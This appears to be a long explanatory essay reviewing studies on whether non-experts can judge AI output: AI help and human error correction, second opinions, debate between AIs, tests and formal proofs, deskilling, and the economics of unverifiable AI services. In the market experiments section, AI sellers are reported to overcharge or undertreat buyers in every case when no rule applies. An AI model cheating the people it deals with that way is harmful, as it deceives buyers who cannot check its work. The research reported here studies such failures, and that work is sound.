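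One kind of help gave people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply pick the one it rated highest. The other kind used Google's model Gemini, which split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but with its candidate answers, that fell to 20.6%. For Gemini, the rate went from 36.2% to 21.8%. The accuracy rates that Shi and colleagues report imply the following breakdown for Sonnet.

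| Of every 100 items | Without help | With Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| People right overall | 62.5 | 61.7 |

With help, people agreed with Sonnet more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the bottom row shows little change. But the score a perfect referee could reach fell to 72.4%, because people corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

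These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. Still, corrections fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help.

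Two findings suggest what may have gone wrong. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people rarely picked the right one. On the questions about lying, only 11% of those who chose a candidate picked correctly. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking, but the wrong answers Sonnet ranked first may also have sounded the most convincing. On questions about culture, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

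With help, people became worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, which could matter in practice. They recognised 89.7% of these plans as unsafe without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers, and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Help made them better at recognising safe plans.

Shi and colleagues also looked for a rule that would pick whichever answer was right, the people's or the AI's, for example by following the more confident one. They tried 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate overall. A novice deciding whether to overrule an AI has the same problem, usually with much less data.

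Other kinds of help may work better. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them any advice. A novice can do both with an ordinary chatbot by asking for sources first and its conclusion last, but may not know enough to interpret the sources.

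### Asking a second AI

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often ask another chatbot. This is Goldman's second kind of evidence, agreement among experts, and he explained when it should count. Imagine a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. A follower's agreement tells an outsider nothing new, however reliable the guru is, because the follower would have agreed anyway. A second opinion Y in favour of a claim adds to a first opinion X only if

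P(Y agrees with X | X is right) > P(Y agrees with X | X is wrong).

In a simple calculation, a second person's agreement with X multiplies the odds that X is right by the probability that the person would agree if X were right, divided by the probability that they would agree if X were wrong. A blind follower would agree in either case, so both probabilities equal 1 and the odds stay the same.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's case against it depends on a principle about independence that is not true in general. With AI systems, researchers can at least measure how much the mistakes overlap. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, and of 0.41 between a model's errors and those of unaided people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both fail on exactly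 the same items.

Suppose a novice gets a second opinion, and each of the two advisers answers 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, close to the accuracy in that study.

| Second adviser | Error correlation | The two agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 55% | 78% |
| Unaided people | 0.41 | 73% | 71% |
| Another AI | 0.60 | 82% | 68% |

Asking a second AI is better for finding reasons to doubt an answer than for confirming it. Before asking anyone else, the user could be 65% sure of the first AI's answer. If a second AI agrees, they can be only 68% sure. If the two AIs give opposite answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so the chance that the first was right falls to 50%.

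The correlation comes from one pair of models and from items the researchers chose because they were difficult for AI, so other models and questions would give different numbers. Asking the same model twice would probably be even less useful. A human second opinion helps only if the person knows something about the subject. The online workers were about as accurate as the AI on these items, but someone who guesses at a tax law question adds nothing, even though their errors are independent of the AI's.

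A second AI may be more useful as a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argue for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judging in three of five combinations of models, where it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

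The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated the criticism as one more opinion. Because they tested only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. All the judges were AI models, so human novices might behave differently. A novice could easily find a more knowledgeable critic but may be unable to check its criticism. Checking is easier if the critic names something anyone can try, such as an input that makes the program give an absurd answer.

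### Hearing both sides

Carro and colleagues tested whether people judge better after reading two AIs argue against each other. AI safety researchers call this method debate, and the idea behind it is that a false claim may be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Reading a debate gives people something like Goldman's first kind of evidence.

Participants chose which of two statements was true about a scientific or technological subject they were unlikely to know well. One pair was about whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research into them. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and answered again. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers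 by 1976, which someone might remember without knowing anything about American aviation policy.

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 41.3% chose the right statement beforehand and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

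Debate produced a real but modest gain, since guessing would get 50% right. The researchers balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about the general subject, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Most of the improvement came from these people, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The group that read a debate and the group that questioned an adviser also started from different levels, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

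The single adviser was also less reliable than a real one usually is. The researchers had it argue for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, so people who always believed it would not have improved much. An everyday chatbot argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct, so deferring to it can still raise a novice's accuracy. The experiment is better evidence that a persuasive AI can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

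Carro and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that the benefit transferred to related questions. In a separate group of 89 people, who answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the final score was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers also point out that this score was close to the 57.6% of the people who answered the question under debate. With groups this small, however, the true difference could be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction, so the similarity is weak evidence of transfer.

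Novices may also do better by combining their opinions. When people who had read the same debate were grouped into threes after the fact, the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. In another part of the study, discussing the question with each other after reading the debate left people's accuracy at about 62% but made them more confident. These results are consistent with Goldman's point about independence, because people who vote separately cannot follow one another.

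### Checking an answer you have already seen

In a debate, the reader doesn't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly. Ordinary users see its answer first and then decide whether to believe it, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is right, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues tested two ways to help people in this position, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told people that the AI was usually but not always right.

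In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone had got exactly three of each person's four questions right. People got 71% right after talking to it, so they would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no difference to their overall accuracy, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both sides may therefore help people catch errors, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

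People still answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or did both. A novice can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so asking the same question in several ways is a reasonable tactic. It won't reveal an error that the AI makes consistently, and Recchia and colleagues expect it to work less well as AI systems improve.

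The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answer. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

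The list did not help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who spent about 16 hours each on research did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. The models are now old, but newer ones could make this worse, because users who expect them to be right may look less hard for errors.

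Novices can still learn something from research, such as whether a legal rule exists. But neither the time someone spends checking an answer nor their confidence afterwards is good evidence that the answer is right.

### Tests

For some work, a machine can do part of the checking, so the novice doesn't have to decide whom to believe. A software test runs a program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. Novices can sometimes supply the examples. A shop owner who can't read code may know exactly how much the shop took last Tuesday, and can check whether a new bookkeeping program gets the same total. Unusual examples are often the most useful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, testing a charge with an equal refund revealed an error that more ordinary examples did not.

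A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tested. Even tests for programming competitions accept some wrong programs. Elasky and colleagues used a collection of competition problems with new tests, which accept fewer wrong programs than the original tests.

Tests can reject good work too. Shi and colleagues used software to mark people's answers to true-or-false questions about culture. The software accepted answers in the form "1: TRUE" but discarded answers such as "1. TRUE", so it threw out 25.8% of the answers from people without help and almost none from people using Gemini's smaller questions, whose screen controlled the format. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of Gemini's help on those questions. The researchers found and fixed the problem, but a novice who had asked an AI for the same analysis might have seen only a clear result in favour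 of AI help.

If an AI writes the tests as well as the program, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the shop owner asks for a count of active customers, meaning people who have bought something this year. The AI takes it to mean everyone who has ever bought something, and writes a program and ten tests using that definition. The program passes all ten tests. The shop owner, using their knowledge of the shop, could catch the mistake without knowing how to program by counting the active customers in a small sample by hand.

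### Formal proofs

A formal proof can cover every case. Someone writes a precise statement, such as that a program never crashes on any input, and a proof of it in a language that a computer can process. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. The result doesn't depend on the author's credentials or fluency, so an AI's proof has to meet the same standard as a professor's. People can know that the statement holds without understanding the proof.

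Such proofs have usually taken too much expert work for all but a few projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If an AI writes the proof, someone with no training in formal verification can have one, but they still need to know what it covers.

For example, an AI might prove that programs built from a particular software library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run only one task at a time and their input stays below a set size. A proof checker can confirm this, but the user has to judge whether it is what they need. Their program may run several tasks at once or take larger inputs, which the proof doesn't cover. A program without memory errors can also still calculate the wrong answer. Someone who hears only that the library is "formally verified" might assume the proof rules out all of these problems.

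Stating the right thing to prove is also harder than it looks. Suppose a novice asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of customers by name, with a proof that the result is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, because an empty list has no names out of order. The proof also needed to show that every customer on the original list appears in the result. Specialists in formal verification know to look for gaps like this, but a novice may not notice one until the program has deleted customers.

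Even so, judging the statement is usually easier than judging the program and its proof. The statement may be only a few lines long, and an AI can explain it in plain language. The novice has to trust that explanation, but they can test it by asking whether the statement allows specific bad results, such as a missing customer.

Some statements still take specialist knowledge to judge. For a calculator like the ones Uddin tested, a proof could show that the program correctly applies a fall-clearance formula to every input. The site foreman would still need an engineer to confirm that the formula is right for the workers' safety equipment.

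## Does using AI build the missing competence?

Novices would need fewer substitutes for judgement if using AI taught them to judge its work. Suppose the tenant gets the deposit back and starts using AI to write letters for neighbours in similar disputes. After fifty letters, the tenant might have learned a fair amount of housing law, or might only have become quicker at prompting the AI.

Practice like this could improve the tenant's ability to produce good letters with AI, to write a good letter without it, and to tell when an AI's letter gets the law wrong. People can have one of these abilities without the others. Most research so far has not tested the third. A test of it would mix sound letters with flawed ones and record how often the tenant catches the flawed letters and how often they wrongly flag the sound ones.

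### Programming students with ChatGPT

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 59 computer science students, mostly beginners, 30 minutes to solve three introductory C programming problems. About half used ChatGPT, and the rest used Google with its AI features switched off. The students answered ten questions from memory about programming concepts and the code they had submitted, once after the session and again 48 hours later. The researchers analysed the results of 55 students.

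The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

| | With ChatGPT (29) | With Google (26) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% | 1.24 |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | 0.71 |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% | 0.77 |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% | 1.05 |
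| Feeling of ownership, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.11 |

The students who used ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. The gap in recall hardly changed over the two days, so they seem to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Only two of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship of their code, compared with half of the students who used Google, and 11 named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author.

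Time may explain part of the difference in recall, because the students with ChatGPT spent about 16 minutes on the problems and the others about 24. Fifteen of the students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The averages combine both groups, so we can't tell whether those who wrote their own code remembered as much as the students without AI.

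Students who remember a program can't necessarily write or check one. Straight after the session, 85% of the Google users and 48% of the ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of their own code, but people remember what they typed better than what they pasted. Bergh and colleagues did not ask anyone to write a new program without ChatGPT or to find a mistake in existing code.

### Developers learning a new library

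*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closer to testing the skills people need to supervise AI. The researchers gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

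Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, although the difference given in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points. The developers who used AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which tested whether developers could find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI got better at this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

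The researchers also watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups.

| How developers used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
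| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Developers who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix errors, as many novices do, scored lowest and took the longest. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able from the start.

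*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in a larger experiment, in which 585 people solved fraction problems. About half had help on the first 11 problems from GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the group that never had it.

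Among people who had access to AI, those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who had not used it solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand.

### When AI helps people learn

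AI can also help people learn, especially when learning is the aim. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to use either the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except language models.

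In an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the others 48%. Twenty people in the group without ChatGPT had dropped out by then, compared with nine in the group with it, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The subject may also have favoured the ChatGPT users, since people can learn about a language model's strengths and limitations by using it for nine hours.

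The best predictor of how much students gained from ChatGPT was what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence", meaning skill at writing prompts, checking the answers and refining the results. Grades and previous knowledge did not predict gains. Beginners with this skill gained the most, and much more than beginners without it. It is unclear what the researchers measured, because they describe the competence in one place as a self-rating and in another as something they inferred from behaviour. Since the competence includes checking answers, the finding may partly mean that people learn more from AI if they can already tell when it is wrong.

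Beginners who used ChatGPT without guidance scored 38%. Those who also received a map of the main topics in a suggested order scored 45%, though the evidence for this difference is weak. A fourth hour of study each day made no difference. Novices often don't know what to ask, and a list of topics helps with that, while extra time does not.

Other experiments have also found benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI learned more in the same time, as measured by tests taken without AI immediately afterwards and a week later. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that practising cover letters with AI improved people's later unaided writing, and that just looking at an AI-revised example worked equally well. Examples may teach less about data analysis, because most of what makes a cover letter good is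 visible in the letter, while a finished analysis may not show why its author chose one definition over another.

The evidence is less encouraging for people who use AI to get a job done. Trattner (2026) recounts in *Verification Learning Theory* that BCG consultants who had used GPT-4 for data science knew no more about the subject afterwards than those who had used ordinary online resources. In the think-aloud study, novices delivered fairly complete notebooks that they could not explain.

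People may learn more from working with AI in a field they already know. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites research in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except among the elite. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the study inferred AI use from practice records.

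### Has anyone tested judgement?

None of the main experiments directly tested whether practice with AI made people better at judging its output.

| Experiment | Doing the task with AI | Afterwards, without AI | Judging AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students writing C programs | Program scores | Recall of concepts and their own code | Not tested |
| Developers learning Trio | Speed and completion | Quiz on concepts, reading code and debugging | Indirectly, through the debugging questions |
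| Fraction problems | Problems solved | Three more problems | Not tested |
| Studying language models | Not tested | Exam | Not tested |

Of these four, only the fraction experiment had people do the same kind of task again without AI. The others tested what people knew or remembered. The debugging questions come closest to testing judgement, but people answering them usually know there is a bug, while people using AI have to suspect one first.

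Rani and colleagues tested a related kind of judgement in a four-week study, which Trattner (2026) describes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. Talking with an AI helped people judge whether claims were true. Straight after these conversations, they also judged new claims without the AI, and their accuracy on these fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so something else, such as boredom, may have caused the decline.

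Repeated use alone does not seem to build the missing competence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a consistently wrong AI only when they found out the right answers. Teaching people about an AI's weaknesses has not reliably worked either. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an earlier attempt that made people more accurate when working with an image-recognition system, but not when answering exam questions with a language model.

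Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, gave students practice at repairing AI output. In a programming course at the University of Auckland, 917 students wrote prompts for an AI. When it produced a correct program, the software usually added a small bug before showing it to them. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the bug was planted than when their own prompt had caused the failure. Some said they had become more careful about checking. However, automatic tests told the students that the program had failed, so they practised repairing code but not deciding whether it needed repair. The researchers did not test them later.

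### Can people learn to supervise without producing?

People may not need to learn to write programs or legal letters if they can supervise the AI that writes them. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report from a workshop on computing courses, describes assignments based on this idea, in which students test, criticise and repair AI-written code instead of writing their own. Writing code does not automatically make people good at debugging, as Pădurean and colleagues point out, so students who only write code may not learn to supervise AI either.

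Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn to evaluate work by doing it. A simplified version of the model is

next year's skill = (1 − δ) × this year's skill + g,

where δ is the share of the skill that fades each year and g is what a person learns from doing the work. If AI does all the work, g is zero. With δ at 0.1, a specialist who stopped doing the work would have about 35% of their skill left after ten years, and a novice would never acquire any. If the model is right, a shortage of good reviewers will appear only when today's beginners should have become senior. Gan notes that this prediction is untested.

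Someone who thinks people can learn supervision directly would add a term to the equation for what they learn by checking AI output. The disagreement is about how large that term can be for someone who has never done the work.

Trattner's theory suggests that using AI could build substantial competence at simple checks. Suppose an AI says there is not enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial was on trained athletes. Someone who copies this verdict learns little, but someone who has to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict must compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim. They can learn this check without ever running a trial, and later apply it to a claim about a reading app.

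The theory assumes that learners then read a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. It also predicts that people learn less from an AI they believe is more reliable, because they check it less. So far, Trattner has only simulated the theory's consequences.

Other flaws are harder to catch without having done the work. To notice that an analysis has left something out, a reviewer needs some idea of what it should contain. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that trainee surgeons could become very good at verifying an AI's plan for a fracture without learning to make one. Being able to verify a plan might be enough for an ordinary fracture, but if the patient is unlike those the AI learned from, the surgeon may have to work out the right plan.

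A few months of doing the work by hand might teach people enough about what goes wrong, but nobody knows how much practice they need or how long the benefit lasts. Even experts may lose skill after they start using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed.

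AI's reliability on easy tasks is another obstacle for beginners. One question for the computing workshop was what to do when AI handles introductory topics so well that students have little to criticise. Teachers can plant errors and explain them afterwards, but the tenant writing letters for neighbours has no teacher to do this.

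## Who pays when nobody can check the work?

The tenant who writes letters for neighbours might start charging $20 a letter, though neither the tenant nor the neighbours can tell whether the letters are right about the law. If a letter is wrong, the neighbour may lose a $1,000 deposit while the tenant keeps the $20.

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, as with the colour of a shirt, and an experience good once they have used it, as with a restaurant meal. They may never be able to judge a credence good. For example, a mechanic says a car needs a new part, the driver pays, and the car runs well, but the driver still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

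The same AI output can be a credence good for a novice but not for a specialist. A housing lawyer can look up the rule in the letter before sending it, so the letter is close to a search good for the lawyer. It is a credence good for the neighbour, because even getting the deposit back wouldn't show that the rule was real. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out in *AI as a Credence Good* that buyers of AI services can usually see the price and speed but often can't judge reliability, even after use.

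The neighbour could still pay a lawyer to check the letter. If the lawyer charges $100, that may make sense for a $1,000 deposit but not for a $100 one. Verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to check whether an output is good.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built a model of an economy in which AI makes work cheap but people still have to check it. In simplified notation, the cost of having AI do a task is

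cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of checking the result is

cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long the truth takes to come out, and S is the checker's experience. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while an investment may take years to fail. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out. Computing power does not appear in this expression, so more of it makes work cheaper without making checking cheaper.

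Suppose t is 10 hours. A novice whose experience is 1 and whose wage is $20 an hour would have a verification cost of $200. A specialist whose experience is 20 and whose wage is $200 an hour would have a cost of $100. But if specialists became so scarce that their wage rose to $600 an hour, their cost would rise to $300. Catalini and colleagues call this increase "verification cost disease".

These equations are assumptions about costs, not estimates from data. The second overestimates novices by assuming that they check work slowly but eventually succeed. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers were no more accurate than GPT-4 even after hours of research.

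In the model, a firm can safely use AI for a task if AI is cheaper than a person and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Suppose AI is cheaper for 60 of 100 tasks, people can afford to check 50, and 35 tasks are in both groups. Catalini and colleagues subtract the second number from the first and call the result, here 10, the "measurability gap". This is the minimum number of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than a person but nobody can afford to check. The actual number here is 25, because only 35 of the 60 tasks can be checked. As computing power grows, AI becomes cheaper for more tasks, and both the gap and the actual number rise unless checking also improves.

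Firms may use AI for those 25 tasks anyway. Suppose checking the work costs $100 and prevents an average of $300 in harm, of which the firm would bear a fifth and its customers the rest. Checking would save the firm only $60, so it has no financial reason to do it. Catalini and colleagues show that firms in this position check less than would be best for everyone.

One objection is that AI can make checking easier too. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check and so create false confidence, and the overlap between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors gives this some support. But a checker with some of the same blind spots can still find many errors, and a formal proof checker doesn't depend on an AI's judgement at all. Their model also counts any checking that a machine can do as ordinary work instead of verification, so it is true almost by definition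 that verification depends on people. How much verification will be left for them is unknown, and the model can't predict it.

### Why reliable AI may not sell

If users can't recognise reliability, companies have less reason to provide it. Zhang and colleagues model two companies that each choose between a fast, cheap AI system and one that is more reliable but slower and more expensive to run. The maker of a reliable system can buy a truthful certificate, such as an independent audit, but only some users understand it. The others choose by price and speed, though they would also benefit from reliability.

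Let v be the value of the extra reliability to each user, ℓ the cost to each user of the slower speed, and λ the share of users who understand the certificate. The average advantage that users see in the reliable system is

λv − ℓ.

Suppose reliability is worth $10 to each user, the reliable system's slower speed costs each user $2, and the system costs $3 more per user to run. It would create $5 of net value per user. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average advantage users see is 0.3 × $10 − $2, or $1, which doesn't cover the extra $3, so neither company offers the system. It would be profitable only if more than half of users understood the certificate, even before counting the costs of the certificate and of developing the system.

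Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap". In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay enough for the good ones. The good cars in his example already exist, whereas companies in a quality trap choose not to build a better product even though they could.

If the model is right, novices benefit from using the same AI systems as specialists. A company has to provide reliability if most of its customers can recognise it, and the other customers then get it too. Novices would lose this protection if companies sold them a separate, cheaper product.

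The trap also depends on users not finding out about errors. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which users see an error when it happens and leave, which gives the seller a reason to check the work. The assumption that users see errors is realistic for a program that crashes, but much less so for a wrong unemployment rate that looks normal.

### Market experiments with AI experts

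Buyers of credence goods also have to worry about honesty, because a seller who knows more than they do can cheat them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested what happens when the seller is an AI. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both kinds of problem and cost the seller 6 points, while a cheap one solved only small problems and cost 2. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive one and giving the cheap one. Buyers who didn't trust the sellers could stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

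Erlei first ran markets with human sellers, then replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. He told it to maximise the earnings of the human it sold for. Some versions of the AI also received records of 300 earlier decisions from markets of AIs or of people. The table shows the change in total earnings, in points, for a group of four buyers and four sellers.

| Rule | What the AI received | Buyers | Sellers |
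|---|---|---|---|
| None | Instructions only | −4.5 | +1.2 |
| None | Records of AI markets | −8.9 | +6.0 |
| None | Records of human markets | −8.3 | +5.3 |
| Sellers must solve the problem | Instructions only | −3.3 | +6.6 |
| Sellers must solve the problem | Records of AI markets | +2.9 | +0.4 |
| Sellers must solve the problem | Records of human markets | −3.3 | +6.5 |

Without a rule, the AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while only about 30% of human sellers cheated at least one buyer. Buyers seem to have expected this, since 66% approached a human seller and only 44% to 50% approached an AI. Sellers gained less from using AI than buyers lost.

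When sellers had to solve the problem, buyers approached human and AI sellers about equally often, at rates of 77% to 78%. But this requirement didn't limit prices, and buyers still usually earned less with AI sellers. They gained only when the AI charged 6 points instead of 8.

The AI in this experiment always knew which treatment the buyer needed, so the results are about honesty and not competence. They are most relevant to businesses that use AI to sell services to people who can't judge them. A novice who asks a chatbot for help directly is in a different position, because chatbots aren't usually instructed to profit at the user's expense.

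In a further experiment, human sellers could choose whether to use an AI and what goal to give it. Many told it to maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. When there was no rule, 80% of buyers approached a seller if they could see the goals, compared with 66% if the goals were hidden, and the market achieved 74% of the possible gains instead of 52%. But sellers earned the most when the AI pursued only their profit and buyers didn't know it, so they have little reason to disclose such a goal voluntarily. Outside a laboratory, buyers would also have to trust that the AI was pursuing the disclosed goal.

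Novices could use their own AI to deal with the seller's AI, but this may not protect them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put GPT-5.1 on both sides of the same kind of market for 16 rounds. The AI buyers went to sellers when prices were low enough, regardless of whether those prices gave the seller a reason to cheat. The AI sellers kept trying to cheat unless the researchers told them to care about the buyers. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had only small effects.

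### Leaving the checking to someone else

A novice can also pass unchecked work to someone who has to check it for free. This happens in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, review the request before accepting it.

In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 developers made with AI agents. They split the developers in half by how many commits (saved sets of changes) each had made on the code-sharing site GitHub, relative to the age of their account. The table compares pull requests from the less experienced half with those from the more experienced half.

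| | Less experienced, compared with more experienced |
|---|---|
| Commits per pull request | 2.15 times as many |
| Files changed | 1.47 times as many |
| Review comments | 4.52 times as many |
| Time until accepted | 5.16 times as long |
| Acceptance rate | 31% lower |

The researchers read the 15 most discussed feature proposals from the less experienced half of developers. In one, the developer kept changing time limits and resubmitting the code, probably because they couldn't reproduce the project's testing environment on their own computer. In another, the developer had trouble making a feature comply with the project's privacy rules. These are largely problems with how well the code fits the project, and a newcomer may not know the project well enough to notice them.

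The comparison can't show how much of the extra work comes from AI, because every pull request in the study involved it. Maintainers probably spent more time on inexperienced contributors before AI too. The measure of experience counts activity on GitHub, so an expert who usually works on private code would look like a beginner. Very active developers may also often contribute to projects where the maintainers already know them, which would speed up the review. A large ratio can also reflect a small difference. For routine maintenance, pull requests from the less experienced half received an average of 0.86 comments, compared with 0.13 for the other half.

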